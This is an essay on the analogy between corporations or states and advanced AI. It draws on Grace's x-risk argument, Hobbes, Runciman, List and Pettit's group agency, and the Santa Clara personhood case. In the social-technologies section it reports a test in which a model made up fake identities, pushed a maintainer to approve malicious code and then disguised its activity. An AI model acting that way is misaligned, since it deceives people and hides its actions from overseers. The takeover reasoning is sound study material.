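# Corporations and other collective agents as an analogy for advanced AI risk

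## The comparison and what it is used for

The corporate analogy for AI risk compares advanced artificial intelligence (AI) to corporations, states and other organisations that act as units. In its simplest form, the analogy starts with a firm that pursues goals and can do things no individual can, such as design an airliner. The firm's goals, chiefly profit, are not exactly those of people, who also want clean rivers and undisturbed sleep. Some researchers fear that future AI systems will fit the same description, so perhaps the world already has a few centuries' experience of living with something like them.

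The computer scientist Benjamin Kuipers argued in *An existing, ecologically-successful genus of collectively intelligent artificial creatures* (2012) that corporations are artificial creatures that already take part in society as intelligent agents. The novelist Charles Stross called them "slow AIs" in a talk in Leipzig (Boing Boing, 2017). *Corporations as Paperclip Maximizers* (2025), a blog post, makes the same comparison using a well-known thought experiment in which an AI whose only goal is to make paperclips turns everything it can reach into paperclips. People who accept the comparison draw opposite lessons from it.

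### The terms

A corporation, or firm, is an organisation that the law treats as separate from the people who own and run it. It is one kind of legal person, a term for anything that can hold legal rights and duties in its own name, whether or not it has a mind. For example, a company can sign a lease and still owe the rent after all its founders have died.

Most companies also have limited liability, which means the owners can lose what they put in but do not owe the company's debts. Suppose a shipping company with assets of ten million pounds causes a spill that costs fifty million to clean up. The shareholders lose their shares, and other people bear the remaining forty million. *From Slaves to Synths?* (2026), a paper on legal personality for AI, notes that company law already struggles with the temptation this creates to take risks at other people's expense. Courts can sometimes "pierce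 the corporate veil" and hold the owners liable when someone has used the company for fraud or injustice.

A collective agent is a group organised so that it forms goals and acts on them as a unit. Firms and states are the usual examples, whereas a bus queue is not a collective agent. States matter to the comparison because the governments of the United States and China are larger and more powerful than any company.

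Economists and lawyers use "agent" in a narrower sense, to mean someone who carries out a task for a principal but has their own interests and information. A homeowner who hires a builder is a principal, and so are shareholders who leave a company to its managers. The builder knows that the homeowner cannot inspect the work behind the plaster. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) applies these ideas to AI agents, which are AI systems that take a series of actions towards a goal with little human direction. An example is a program that is asked to arrange a trip to Lisbon and then searches for options, compares them and pays.

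A superintelligence is a system that far exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks. A pocket calculator does not qualify, because it beats people only at arithmetic.

A system is misaligned if it pursues goals that differ from those its makers or society intended, and its makers and society may want different things. *Legal Alignment for Safe and Ethical AI* (2026) separates the normative problem of choosing which values an AI system should have from the technical problem of getting the system to act on them. Firms have both problems. Managers may enrich themselves at the shareholders' expense, against the owners' wishes, or they may faithfully pursue the owners' profit and pollute a river, against the wishes of the people who live downstream. A writer who calls firms misaligned may mean either failure, and the two have different remedies.

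### The argument for AI risk

Katja Grace (2022), in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, sets out the usual argument in three steps in order to look for holes in it. ("X-risk" is short for existential risk, the risk of human extinction or of something comparably bad.)

The argument begins with the claim that superhuman AI systems, if people build them, will probably pursue goals. Businesses have a reason to want this, since a system that can work out how to meet an objective saves them the labour of steering it. Training might also produce goal-seeking systems unintentionally. And a system whose goals are slightly inconsistent may have reason to make them consistent, and so become more single-minded over time. Grace questions how strongly such systems would pursue goals. An ordinary thermostat pursues a goal of sorts. An extreme one might buy up research and build a mining empire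 to keep a room at 68 degrees, and there are many possible systems between the two. An AI system that works to make Walmart profitable might plan and forecast very well without behaving like the extreme thermostat.

The next step in the argument is that these goals will probably be bad for people, so bad that the outcome is "about as bad as an empty universe by human lights". Nobody knows how to write down human values in full, or how to make sure that training instils one goal rather than another. Some goals also look fine for a while. Grace gives the example of an AI whose only goal is to maximise a company's revenue. It might serve the company well until it had enough influence to pursue revenue in ways that plainly harm society.

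This step relies on the instrumental convergence thesis, which *How to Count AIs* (2026) states as the claim that goal-seeking agents will naturally try to acquire resources. Grace gives the example of one person who wants everything to be red and another who wants everything to be a cube. Both could get their wish, because everything could be a red cube, but if both projects might fail for lack of energy, the two are probably rivals. Here too, she thinks the open question is one of quantity, in this case how much divergence in values is tolerable. Some must be, because people's values differ from one another's without catastrophe.

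The last step is that such systems would be able to prevail. They might do so quickly, through new technology, clever scheming or a cycle in which AI improves AI, or slowly, by accumulating money and influence until people no longer decide much. Grace objects that intelligence and power are different, and that differences in power in the world do not seem to come mainly from differences in intelligence. She concludes that existential risk from AI is a reasonable concern, but does not see how one would come to think it overwhelmingly likely.

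Little in these three steps is specific to computers. Most of the argument still reads naturally with "corporation" in place of "AI system", as Grace shows by rewriting it that way and presenting the result as an objection.

### Three conclusions from one likeness

Robert Miles, who makes videos about AI alignment, groups people who accept the comparison by what they conclude from it. He has observed that their conclusions differ mostly along political lines.

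Some conclude that firms are themselves the threat. Kuipers thinks the risk of a robot takeover is very small, and that the real task is getting corporations to behave as responsible members of society. In *Silicon Valley Is Turning Into Its Own Worst Fear* (2017), the science fiction writer Ted Chiang argues that the technology magnates who warn of superintelligence are describing their own companies, and have "unconsciously created a devil in their own image" (quoted in Salon's *This visionary sci-fi author sees the destruction of human civilization*, 2017). He finds talk of "friendly" AI ironic because society did nothing to align Facebook or Amazon with the public good.

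The psychiatrist Scott Alexander answered Chiang in Slate Star Codex's *Maybe The Real Superintelligent AI Is Extremely Smart Computers* (2018). Alexander accepts much of the comparison. He agrees that firms and future AI systems are both non-human optimisers, processes that push hard towards one outcome regardless of what else people care about. He rejects the further step, which he attributes to Chiang, that fears about AI are therefore absurd. Fusion power plants would work like stars, and nobody infers from the existence of stars that fusion power will never arrive. Some readers replied under the post that Alexander had misread Chiang's essay, which used AI to write about capitalism. They may be right, but on either reading the danger of firms is no reason to think AI is safe.

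Other people find the comparison reassuring. Corporations have contributed greatly to the growth of wealth over the last couple of centuries, with side effects that these people consider minor overall. If corporations are examples of misaligned superintelligence, they see little to fear from more of it.

The remaining view, which appeals to lawyers, is that societies have learned to keep firms useful and more or less under control, and that the same methods might work for AI. *Governing AI Agents* cites the legal scholar Roberto Tallarita, who finds the alignment problem quite similar to the central problem of corporate governance. *Superintelligence and Law* (2026) observes that human law has had to deal for centuries with harm from corporations and governments, which have superhuman capabilities. *Law Informs Code* (2022) describes a thought experiment in which every AI agent is placed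 inside its own company, which must have verified human shareholders, so that the AI takes the role that management has now.

Stross's use of the comparison doesn't exactly match any of these. According to the summary in Equitable Growth's *Must-Read*, he treats the growth of business corporations as a template for thinking about non-human goal-seeking systems in general. This lets him make forecasts without having to judge whether AI will be safe.

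### What an argument by analogy must show

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Analogy and Analogical Reasoning* (2013) describes the general form of an argument by analogy. If a source resembles a target in known respects, and the source has some further feature, then the target plausibly has that feature or a similar one. The philosopher Thomas Reid made such an argument for life on other planets in 1785. He reasoned that they may have inhabitants because, like the Earth, they orbit the sun and turn on their axes, and several have moons.

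The similarities in an argument from analogy must be relevant to its conclusion, and a long list of them is not enough. The philosopher Peter Achinstein pointed out that "has the same colour as" among swans has the same logical properties as "is congruent with" among line segments. Swans of one colour gather in groups, but it would be absurd to expect congruent line segments to do so, because the shared logical properties have nothing to do with gathering.

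The philosopher Paul Bartha proposes two tests that fit the present case well. First, the shared features must be clearly connected, within the source, to the feature one wants to infer. Reid's argument is weak here because he did not show that a planet's moons or rotation have much to do with its inhabitants. Second, there must be no critical difference between the two cases, meaning a difference that breaks that connection. Physicists made great progress by treating heat as a flowing fluid, but then discovered that heat, unlike the fluid, is not conserved. Mary Hesse, who worked on analogy in science, thought this made the comparison unacceptable because conservation was central to the theory of fluid flow.

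The encyclopedia corrects Hesse by adding that whether a difference is essential depends on what one is trying to infer. The comparison between firms and AI may therefore support one of the conclusions above but not another. The strength of the claim also matters, because showing that a danger deserves investigation takes much less than showing that it is probable.

### Five points of comparison

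Five features do most of the work when people argue about firms and AI: goals, ability, speed and copying, human members, and outside checks.

Alexander's example for goals is Facebook. The people in the company know that others enjoy meaningful friendships offline, but the company has no incentive to act on that knowledge. An AI system could likewise contain an accurate picture of human values without acting on it. Companies and AI systems also both run into Goodhart's law, which *Governing AI Agents* quotes: "when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure". For example, if a call centre rewards short calls, some staff will hang up on callers.

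SpaceX can design a better rocket than any single engineer could, because it combines specialists. But Garry Kasparov's chess victory over a worldwide team of internet players suggests that a group often cannot out-think its own best member.

Because AI systems can be copied, an AI workforce could grow faster than a human one. A bank that wants a hundred more analysts has to recruit and train them, which takes months. If an AI system can do the analysts' work, its owner can start a hundred more copies as soon as there are computers to run them on, and every copy will have the same skills and faults.

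Corporations also differ from AI systems in having human members. An accountant whose boss tells her to falsify the books can refuse, resign or call the regulator. *From Slaves to Synths?* treats human membership as a crucial point on which the analogy between corporate and AI personality fails, because corporations are made up of humans and one can ultimately trace their decisions to human agents and shareholders.

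Outside checks are restraints that other parties place on an organisation, such as courts that can fine a company and customers who can go elsewhere. *Superintelligence and Law* warns that lawmakers developed existing law to govern humans and human organisations, and that many of its rules depend on distinctively human characteristics. For example, a fraud rule that depends on the defendant's intent is hard to apply to software. The paper also cites the security expert Bruce Schneier, who worries that an AI's most dangerous actions might be beyond human comprehension, in which case nobody would notice there was anything to check.

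The conclusions depend on these features to very different degrees. The argument that firms are the threat requires that they resemble the feared AI in their goals and be able to do serious harm, but speed and copying hardly matter. It also goes from the feared AI to firms, whereas the other two arguments go from firms to AI. It could fail if human members and outside checks restrain firms in ways that nothing restrains the AI of the thought experiments.

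Using the record of firms to reassure people about AI takes a good deal more argument, because Bartha's first test requires an explanation of why firms turned out to be tolerable. One possible explanation is that firms react slowly, depend on their employees and answer to courts, in which case their record is evidence about AI only to the extent that AI shares those traits. Another is that capable agents with somewhat wrong goals are generally tolerable, in which case the record applies to AI directly. It is hard to tell these explanations apart from the history of firms alone, because every firm in it had human members.

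Methods for controlling corporations could be useful for AI even if AI is far more dangerous than a firm, provided the particular method also works on AI. Disclosure rules work on companies partly because the people who handle the documents can read them and object. Financial pressure may transfer to AI more easily. *How to Count AIs* argues that an AI's desire for resources, usually considered a source of risk, also gives humans leverage over its behaviour, since an agent that needs funds and computing power has something to lose. But the same desire would give the AI a reason to keep those resources where nobody could cut them off.

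## Hobbes's artificial man and the question of group agency

The philosopher Thomas Hobbes published *Leviathan* in 1651, after years of civil war in England. Its main claim is that people can escape such violence only by placing themselves under a single authority. Hobbes called this authority an artificial man and explained in some detail how a crowd of people could act as one.

### How Hobbes makes one person out of many

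In the introduction to *Leviathan* (1651), Hobbes says that life is only a motion of limbs that starts from some part inside. Automata, engines that move themselves by springs and wheels as a watch does, therefore have a kind of artificial life. He adds that people can go further and make an artificial man, and that the state is one, bigger and stronger than the natural men it protects. Sovereignty, the supreme power to command, is its soul. Magistrates are its joints, and reward and punishment are the nerves that make each joint do its duty.

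Hobbes's reference to automata is easy to overinterpret. *Leviathan* mentions them only once, as Bhorat points out in a conference paper on Hobbes and automata. Chapter 16, *Of Persons, Authors, and Things Personated*, explains how many people become one person, and it draws more on law and theatre than on clockwork.

"Person" comes from *persona*, the Latin word for a stage disguise or mask. For Hobbes, a person is someone whose words and actions count either as their own or as representing someone else's. Whoever speaks and acts is the actor, and whoever owns the result is the author. If a wool merchant authorises a servant to buy fifty bales, the merchant owes the money as if he had made the bargain himself. If the servant orders five hundred, the merchant is not bound, and the seller should have asked to see the servant's authority.

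The historian Quentin Skinner (1999), in *Hobbes and the Purely Artificial Person of the State*, traces this idea to Roman law, which could hold the owners of ships and shops liable for what their captains and managers did. He also recalls *A Midsummer Night's Dream*, in which a tinker called Snout plays a wall. Hobbes similarly allows an overseer to represent a bridge in law and collect money for its upkeep in the bridge's name. The bridge cannot authorise anybody, so the overseer's authority has to come from whoever owns or governs the bridge. A thing can therefore be represented as a person without having any thoughts, which also matters when courts treat corporations as legal persons.

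According to Hobbes, a crowd becomes one person when a single representative acts for all of its members with the consent of each. He insists that the unity lies in the representative, so the members can disagree about everything else as long as each has agreed to accept the representative's actions as their own. If the representative is an assembly, the majority speaks for it, because opposing votes cancel out. When five vote no and three vote yes, three of the noes cancel the yeses, and the remaining two decide for the assembly. Hobbes also noticed that assemblies can deadlock. One with an even number of members may tie, and one in which every member has a veto will often be unable to act when it most needs to, especially in war.

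Skinner presents it as a puzzle what kind of person Hobbes's state is, since Hobbes writes that it commands and makes law, but also that it is "but a word, without substance". In 1999 Skinner argued that the state is a "purely artificial" person, one that, like a bridge, cannot authorise its own representative. The political theorist David Runciman replied in *What kind of person is Hobbes's state?* (2000) that it is a person "by fiction", to which people attribute actions that it does not truly perform. Skinner later accepted Runciman's view, though the two had never been far apart. Both distinguish the state from the ruler and from the ruled, which helps to explain how a state can still owe money after the king who borrowed it has died.

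Both readings seem to conflict with chapter 16, which says that nobody can represent things like bridges until there is a civil government. It is hard to see how the government itself could have started out as one of those things. A simpler reading avoids this problem by taking Hobbes to mean that the sovereign represents each subject directly, and that "the state" is a name for this arrangement. The choice affects the comparison with AI because Skinner's and Runciman's readings include a third entity, besides rulers and subjects, that one might compare to a machine, while the simpler reading includes only people and the permissions they have given one another.

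### Companies inside the state

The state is the only artificial person in *Leviathan* with nobody above it. In chapter 22, *Of Systems Subject, Politicall, and Private*, Hobbes discusses the groups beneath it, such as colonies, universities and merchant companies. He calls a group created by the sovereign a body politic, and its representative always has limited powers. Some of the limits come from letters patent, a public document under the sovereign's seal that sets out the body's business. Hobbes doubts that anyone could write down every limit, so the ordinary law of the land applies to anything the letters leave out. AI developers have a similar difficulty, since no set of instructions covers every case. But Hobbes could assume that the people running a company already knew the ordinary law and had reason to fear it.

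When an assembly exceeds its powers, Hobbes holds the assembly and every member who voted for the act responsible. Members who voted against it are innocent, and he advises dissenters to get their objection on record. Such a body can't suffer corporal punishment, but the sovereign can fine it or dissolve it, which Hobbes treats as capital punishment. Hobbes's merchants don't have limited liability. If their company borrows from an outsider, each of them is liable for the whole debt.

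Hobbes did not expect these companies to serve the public, because merchants incorporate to increase their own gains. A company with the sole right to trade with a foreign country has a double monopoly. At home it is the only buyer of goods for that market and the only seller of goods from it. It can therefore pay local producers as little and charge local customers as much as it likes.

In chapter 29, on what weakens or dissolves a commonwealth, Hobbes delivers his best-known insult to corporations, writing that a great number of them are like many lesser commonwealths in the bowels of a greater one, "like wormes in the entrayles of a naturall man". He counts this among the less dangerous diseases of a state. Divided sovereignty worries him far more, and he compares one form of it to a man he had seen with another man growing out of his side.

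An artificial agent in *Leviathan* can therefore be in the position of a company or of the sovereign. A company can do harm, but the sovereign can read its charter, fine it and shut it down. Nothing can do that to the sovereign, and Hobbes thought it pointless to try, because whoever could judge and punish the sovereign would become the new sovereign and need a judge too, without end. An AI system that its developer can inspect and switch off is in roughly the company's position. The superintelligence in the usual argument for AI risk would be closer to the position of the sovereign, for which Hobbes offers no method of control.

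### Runciman's handover

In *The Handover*, Runciman (2023) builds a history of the modern world on Hobbes's artificial man. He had already brought the comparison to a conference of AI researchers in a talk called *States, corporations, thinking machines* (2017). Runciman argues that people have been making artificial versions of themselves with superhuman powers for several hundred years, in the form of modern states and corporations. These have helped to double life expectancy and lift much of the world out of poverty, but they have also fought world wars and could make the planet uninhabitable. He calls this transformation "the First Singularity" because he thinks it is comparable to the Singularity futurists predict, in which advances in machines transform human life.

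Runciman thinks Hobbes's state is more like an algorithm than a robot, because nobody can touch it and it is a procedure that people know only by its results. The historian of science George Dyson went further and read Hobbes as describing a diffuse artificial organism, rather like a modern computer network. Runciman rejects this reading because Hobbes never credits the state with any intelligence of its own. Hobbes thought that groups were usually stupider than their members, and he wanted a state that would keep working even with a fool in charge.

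In Runciman's view, the state's advantage is what he calls superagency, the ability to make things happen on a superhuman scale. He illustrates the difference between thinking and acting with a management training exercise in which a team has to cross an imaginary river on a few pieces of paper. The team has to combine its members' bodies into a sort of bridge and also agree on a plan. Other groups do only one of these. The slaves who built the pyramids supplied strength but had no say in the design, while a team of architects can design a building without doing any of the physical work. This fits Grace's point that power and intelligence are different things, but the distinction offers little comfort, because an agent no cleverer than the people around it may still be far too strong for them.

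Runciman also claims that people can replicate modern states and firms, which gives them more in common with smart machines than with ancient Rome. Denmark and South Korea are very different, yet much the same institutions have made both prosperous. But this copying is less complete than copying software, because a country that adopts Denmark's civil service rules still has to find and train its own civil servants.

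Runciman fears that the old artificial agents, states and corporations, will join up with the new ones, AI systems. So far, states and corporations have remained partly human, because every order has to pass through somebody. AI might change that. In *Lewis-Runciman transcript*, a conversation with the journalist Helen Lewis, he gives the example of nuclear deterrence, which works like a game of chicken. Each side wants the other to believe that it won't swerve, and a state can make its threats more credible by removing the humans who might have qualms. Runciman says that China is investing in AI weapons for exactly this reason, with Taiwan in mind. He gives no evidence for the motive, but the incentive is real. He adds that states and corporations control the threats of nuclear war, climate change, engineered disease and killer robots, so if any of these threats kills everyone, it will be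 because people lost control of those organisations.

The same conversation took place just after OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, in November 2023. Runciman compared this to being fired by ChatGPT, because the company's internal structure had defeated its most famous member. Altman was back within days, after nearly all of the company's employees threatened to leave. This weakens the example, because the structure worked only until the people in it refused to go along. Runciman fears that AI could remove this kind of refusal.

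Reviewers were divided over the book. Smith, in *Cyborgs Old & New*, found it compelling and concluded from it that states and corporations are both a model for understanding AI and the best means of restraining it, so people would have to repair those institutions first, and quickly. Bryan Appleyard, in Engelsberg Ideas' *Leviathan 2.0* (2023), praised the book's clarity but said it "rambles slightly" and reaches no neat conclusions.

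Eagleton (2023), in *David Runciman's armchair politics*, was much harsher. He objects to the "we" who supposedly handed over control, and asks whether it includes the millions of Indians who died as a result of British colonialism. He argues that the liberal state served a particular class and was never an impersonal machine, and he calls the handover "a smash-and-grab". Runciman's introduction does list colonial exploitation among the horrors that states and corporations have unleashed, but I don't think this answers Eagleton's question about ownership.

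If a state acts for some of its people against others, asking whether it is aligned with "humanity" obscures whose instructions it follows. The same is true of an AI system that faithfully serves one company.

Eagleton also complains that Runciman never defines "artificial" and uses it as though it meant "collective". The complaint has some merit, though Runciman does say he thinks modern states are distinctive because they act in their own right and work regardless of who staffs them. But a critic can reply that only people act, and that "the state decided" is shorthand for what some of them did.

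### The discursive dilemma

The philosophers Christian List and Philip Pettit answer that critic in *Group Agency* (2011), starting from a definition of an agent that doesn't mention humans. In List's version, as Fourie summarises it in *A three-dimensional typology of agency for advanced AI systems* (2026), an agent has states that represent how things are, states that encode how it would like things to be, and a capacity to act on both. A firm seems to qualify because it has accounts and forecasts that represent its situation, targets that encode its preferences, and staff and money with which to act. It is harder to say whether the firm's views are more than a tally of its members' views.

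Suppose three directors, A, B and C, must decide whether to build a factory. They agree that they should build it if and only if demand will last (P) and the site is safe (Q). A accepts both claims, B accepts only P, and C accepts only Q.

| | P: demand will last | Q: the site is safe | P and Q: build |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| B | Yes | No | No |
| C | No | Yes | No |
| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

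Each director is consistent, but majorities hold that demand will last, that the site is safe, and that these are not both true. This is the discursive dilemma. Hobbes's subtraction of votes gives a clear answer to each of the three questions, but the three answers cannot all be true.

To be consistent, the board must overrule a majority of its directors on at least one question. If it votes on P and Q and accepts whatever follows, it builds a factory that two of its three directors oppose. If it votes only on whether to build, it rejects the factory and must then also reject P or Q, even though a majority accepts each.

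With three conditions, the board's decision can contradict the view of every director. Suppose A accepts the first and second, B the first and third, and C the second and third. Each condition has two votes out of three, so a board that votes on the conditions will build, although each director rejects one condition and therefore thinks it should not.

List and Pettit proved in 2002 that clever voting rules cannot avoid this problem. Their theorem concerns procedures that accept any consistent set of opinions from each member, give all members equal weight, and settle each proposition by applying the same rule to the members' opinions on that proposition alone. No such procedure can guarantee a complete and consistent set of judgements for the group. To be consistent, a group must therefore let its judgement on one matter depend on its judgements about others, not just on what its members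 think about that matter.

The problem is hard to avoid when a group makes decisions over time. Pettit gives the example of a political party that decides in March not to raise taxes and in June to spend more on defence. In September its members vote on whether to spend more on other things. A majority may favour this, each for coherent reasons, but the party would then have promised money it does not have. If it wants voters to take it seriously, it has to keep to its earlier decisions, whatever its members now prefer.

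This is a good argument that a group's views can differ from its members' views even when nobody behaves badly, but it doesn't show that this happens in every organisation. A group can escape the dilemma by letting one person decide everything, which is close to the monarchy that Hobbes preferred, and a firm with a domineering founder may have few opinions that are not the founder's. The dilemma shows how an organisation could adopt a policy that none of its members would have chosen. That is only the first part of the worry about misaligned goals, and the dilemma gives no reason to expect that groups will seek power or resources.

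List extended the argument to AI in *Group Agency and Artificial Intelligence* (2021). He argues that firms and AI systems are both non-human agents that can affect the social world, so they raise some of the same moral and regulatory problems. Fourie describes him as holding that agency can run on biological, social or electronic "hardware". List tentatively allows that some AI systems might one day bear responsibility, as he thinks corporations can. He also suggests that regulators should permit autonomous systems in high-stakes settings only if the systems can function as moral agents or somebody has agreed in advance to accept liability.

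### Intentions "as if"

Philosophers argued about corporate intentions for decades before anyone applied the argument to AI. According to Fourie, Peter French held that a corporation's internal decision structure, made up of an organisational chart and rules for making decisions, turns the acts of individuals into a decision of the corporation. Manuel Velasquez replied that actions always originate in the members, although the corporation shapes what they intend and carries it out.

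Velasquez later distinguished a person's intrinsic intentions, which reside in a conscious mind, from the intentions of a group, which are only "as if". Attributing intentions to a group is sometimes a description by analogy, as when a newspaper reports that a bank is nervous, and sometimes a decision about how to treat the group, as when the law declares that a company counts as having intended something. The second kind is close to what Runciman finds in Hobbes, where people make the state a person by agreeing to treat it as one.

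He could accept everything in the table above and still say that the actions of the three directors fully explain the unwanted factory, since they chose their voting rule and could change it tomorrow. List and Pettit would answer that anyone who deals with the company over many years will predict its behavior better from its past commitments than by polling its directors. Both can be right, because he is describing where the company's actions come from and they are describing how to explain them.

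Whether the intentions are real matters a good deal for blame and punishment, but less for safety. A chess program may have only "as if" intentions, but its opponent should still expect it to take an undefended queen. Velasquez's earlier point, that corporate actions originate in people, is more relevant to AI. An AI system has no human members for its actions to originate in, so if Velasquez is right, firms are less like the feared AI than they appear.

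### Large models as social technologies

Other critics accept that AI resembles large organisations but deny that the resemblance has anything to do with agency. The political scientist Henry Farrell, the psychologist Alison Gopnik, the statistician Cosma Shalizi and the sociologist James Evans argued this in *Large AI models are cultural and social technologies*, published in *Science* in 2025. They think it is a mistake to treat large models as intelligent agents in the making. In their view, a large model reorganises information that people have produced and lets other people use it, as writing, print and libraries did before.

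Markets and bureaucracies also condense information. A price reduces what thousands of buyers and sellers know about tin to one number, and a tax office reduces a household to a few boxes on a form. Both summaries leave a lot out, but they let people coordinate on a scale that would otherwise be impossible. If large models belong in this family, the useful questions are who gains and who loses from the new summaries, and what institutions societies will need around them. It would then make no more sense to ask whether a model will turn against its makers than to ask the same of a price.

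The comparison groups together things that List and Pettit would separate. A market has no goals and makes no decisions, so on their account it is not an agent. A tax office can send bailiffs, and it belongs to a state, which does have goals. Something can be both a way of processing information and part of an agent.

The argument is also stronger for a model that answers questions than for an AI agent. Fourie reports that Barandiaran and Almendros deny that current language models are agents at all, because they think an agent must maintain its own boundaries and set its own norms, as living things do. But he also describes a disclosure by the UK's AI Security Institute about a cybersecurity test of Anthropic's Mythos 5 model. While pursuing its assigned goal, the model researched the maintainers of a piece of software, invented several fake identities and tried to persuade one maintainer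 to approve malicious code. When challenged, it altered its earlier activity to look harmless. This is a single incident, and people had chosen the goal and set up the test. Still, the model's behaviour fits List's definition of an agent quite well and is hard to reconcile with comparisons to a library or a price.

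## Santa Clara v. Southern Pacific and the corporation as a legal person

Courts gave corporations rights long before philosophers began arguing about whether a group can have intentions. In *We the Corporations*, a history of how American firms won constitutional rights, Adam Winkler (2018) explains that the eighteenth-century English jurist William Blackstone called the corporation an "artificial person". Blackstone meant that it could own property, make contracts and go to court in its own name, and that it continued to exist after its members died. He also thought it could not commit a crime. Nobody could imprison or beat it, and it could not swear an oath.

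American courts have since added many rights to Blackstone's list. The most famous addition came in 1886 in Santa Clara v. Southern Pacific, a tax case that the Supreme Court decided on the question of which officials should have valued some fences.

### The tax dispute

Under California's 1879 constitution, the owner of mortgaged property, such as a farm, paid tax on its value minus the mortgage, and the lender paid tax on the rest. Railroads got no such deduction. If a railroad ran through more than one county, a state board valued it in full and did not have to notify the company or listen to its objections.

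Lawyers for the Southern Pacific Railroad Company gave the court the example of a farmer and a railroad that own neighbouring tracts of land, each worth $100,000 and mortgaged for $80,000. At a tax rate of 2 per cent, the farmer owes $400 because he can deduct the mortgage, while the railroad cannot and owes $2,000. The difference mattered a lot to Southern Pacific. In 1881 the board valued its California line at about $11.7 million. The company owed about $30.9 million on a mortgage that covered both the line and more than eleven million acres of land, so a deduction might have removed most of the tax on the line.

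The company did not pay, and the counties sued. The federal Circuit Court for the District of California heard San Mateo County's case first, in August 1882, in *The Railroad Tax Cases*. One of the two judges was Stephen Field, a Supreme Court justice who also heard cases on circuit. The railroad relied on the Fourteenth Amendment, adopted in 1868 after the Civil War. The amendment forbids a state to take any person's life, liberty or property without due process of law, or to deny any person the equal protection of the laws. The county replied that the amendment existed to protect freed slaves and that a corporation was not a "person" in the relevant sense. It also argued that the tax rules were conditions on the railroad's continued existence as a corporation.

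Field ruled for the railroad. He agreed that the treatment of freed slaves had prompted the amendment, but thought its wording was general enough to cover everybody. He saw a corporation as a group of people who had joined for some lawful business, and thought it would be strange if they lost the protection of their property by doing so. He reasoned that a tax on the company's land lowers the value of its shareholders' shares, so the courts should look past the company's name to the people it represents.

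This reasoning also limited what the railroad could claim. Field said that the guarantees of life and liberty did not extend to corporations, because the members' lives and liberties are not the company's. He also said that a corporation did not have all the privileges of a citizen. He knew how the decision would look, and wrote that many Californians already believed the railroads were powerful enough to disturb the administration of the law.

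### Conkling's journal

The San Mateo case reached the Supreme Court, where Roscoe Conkling argued for the railroad in December 1882. Conkling was a former senator who had turned down a seat on the Court earlier that year. He had served on the congressional committee that drafted the Fourteenth Amendment. He produced an unpublished journal of the committee's meetings and told the justices that an early draft had protected "citizens". According to Conkling, the committee had changed the word to "persons" to include corporations.

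Winkler says the drafters never changed the wording in the way Conkling described and were not trying to slip protections for business into the Constitution. The legal scholar Joshua Macey writes in *What Corporate Veil*, a review of Winkler's book, that a turning point in corporate rights "was built on a fabrication".

It is hard to tell how much the fabrication mattered. The Court never ruled on the San Mateo case because of a procedural problem, so no opinion shows what the justices thought of the journal. Field had also accepted the railroad's position almost three months before Conkling spoke, for reasons that did not depend on any secret intention of the drafters.

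### The fences and the headnote

The issue returned to the Supreme Court in January 1886, when it heard three similar cases together. According to the official report of *Santa Clara County v. Southern Pacific Railroad Company*, the county wanted $13,366.53 in tax for 1882, plus penalties and interest. Before the lawyers began, Chief Justice Morrison Waite announced that the Court did not wish to hear argument on whether the equal protection clause applied to these corporations, adding, "We are all of opinion that it does."

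The lawyers spent most of their time on the remaining constitutional questions, chiefly whether the tax itself was unequal. Then D. M. Delmas, for the county, turned to what he called "some minor points". One concerned the fences along the track, which the state board had included in its valuation at $300 a mile. Delmas argued that a fence was as much a part of a railroad as a railing is of a bridge.

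The Court decided the case on state tax law. Justice John Harlan's opinion, issued in May, held that the state board had no power to assess the railroad's fences, because California law classed them as "improvements", which county officials had to value separately, as they did depots and shops. The record did not show how much the fences had added to the total, so nobody could subtract their value, and the whole assessment was void. Harlan wrote that the Court should decide constitutional questions of this kind only when it had to, so it left them undecided.

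Bancroft Davis, the official who published the Court's decisions, nevertheless began his summary of the case by stating that the railroads were persons under the equal protection clause. Such a summary, called a headnote, has no legal authority. Davis had shown his draft to Waite. Waite replied that it reported his remark accurately enough, and that Davis could leave the remark out because the Court had avoided the constitutional question. C. Peter Magrath, Waite's biographer, found these letters in 1963. Some activists later concluded from them that Davis, a railroad insider, had planted corporate personhood in American law largely by himself.

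The historian John Fabian Witt rejects this story in *Debunking a Progressive Constitutional Myth; or, How Corporations Became People, Too* (2012). He writes that all nine justices agreed that the clause covered corporations, and that the question Waite said they had avoided was whether California's tax violated it. Witt is surely right that Davis did not make the rule up, since the official report also gives Waite's announcement in full. But the critics have a point too, because the Court announced a rule of constitutional law without hearing argument or giving reasons, in a case whose outcome did not depend on that rule.

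The Court treated the remark as precedent three years later in *Minneapolis & St. Louis Railway v. Beckwith* (1889), where Field wrote for the Court that corporations were persons under the amendment and that the justices had "so held" in *Santa Clara*. The railroad still lost, because the Court found that an Iowa law making railroads pay double for animals killed on unfenced track did not treat them unequally. In 1906 the Court pointed out in an unrelated case that headnotes are not its own work, but by then a line of decisions supported the rule. Justice Hugo Black argued in a 1938 dissent that "person" had never meant corporations, but his colleagues did not adopt his view.

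### Who used the amendment

Winkler reports that between 1868 and 1912 the Supreme Court decided 28 Fourteenth Amendment cases on the rights of African Americans and 312 on the rights of corporations. He credits the figures to a scholar who set out in 1912 to identify every Fourteenth Amendment case the Court had heard. The scholar was very probably Charles Wallace Collins of the Library of Congress, who published a statistical study of the amendment, *The Fourteenth Amendment and the States*, that year.

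The eleven-to-one ratio measures how often the Court dealt with each kind of claim, not how often the claims succeeded. Corporations lost many of their cases, including *Beckwith*. African Americans lost some of their most important cases, including *Plessy v. Ferguson* (1896), in which the Court upheld racial segregation on trains.

In the 1920s the justices struck down minimum-wage laws and a law on the weight of loaves of bread. Witt notes that in many such cases, though not all, the Court could not have reached its result without first including corporations in the amendment. But corporate personhood was only one of the reasons for these rulings. In 1937 the Court began to uphold minimum-wage laws while still regarding corporations as persons, because it had changed its view of what the amendment protected anyone from.

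### Three theories of the corporation

Lawyers have traditionally explained corporate personhood in one of three ways. Under the fiction theory, a corporation is a creation of the state and has only the rights the state gives it. Under the aggregate theory, it is a number of people acting under one name, so its rights belong to them. Under the real entity theory, which the German jurist Otto von Gierke defended in the nineteenth century, an organised group exists in its own right and the law merely recognises it. List and Pettit's account of group agency gives this last theory some modern support.

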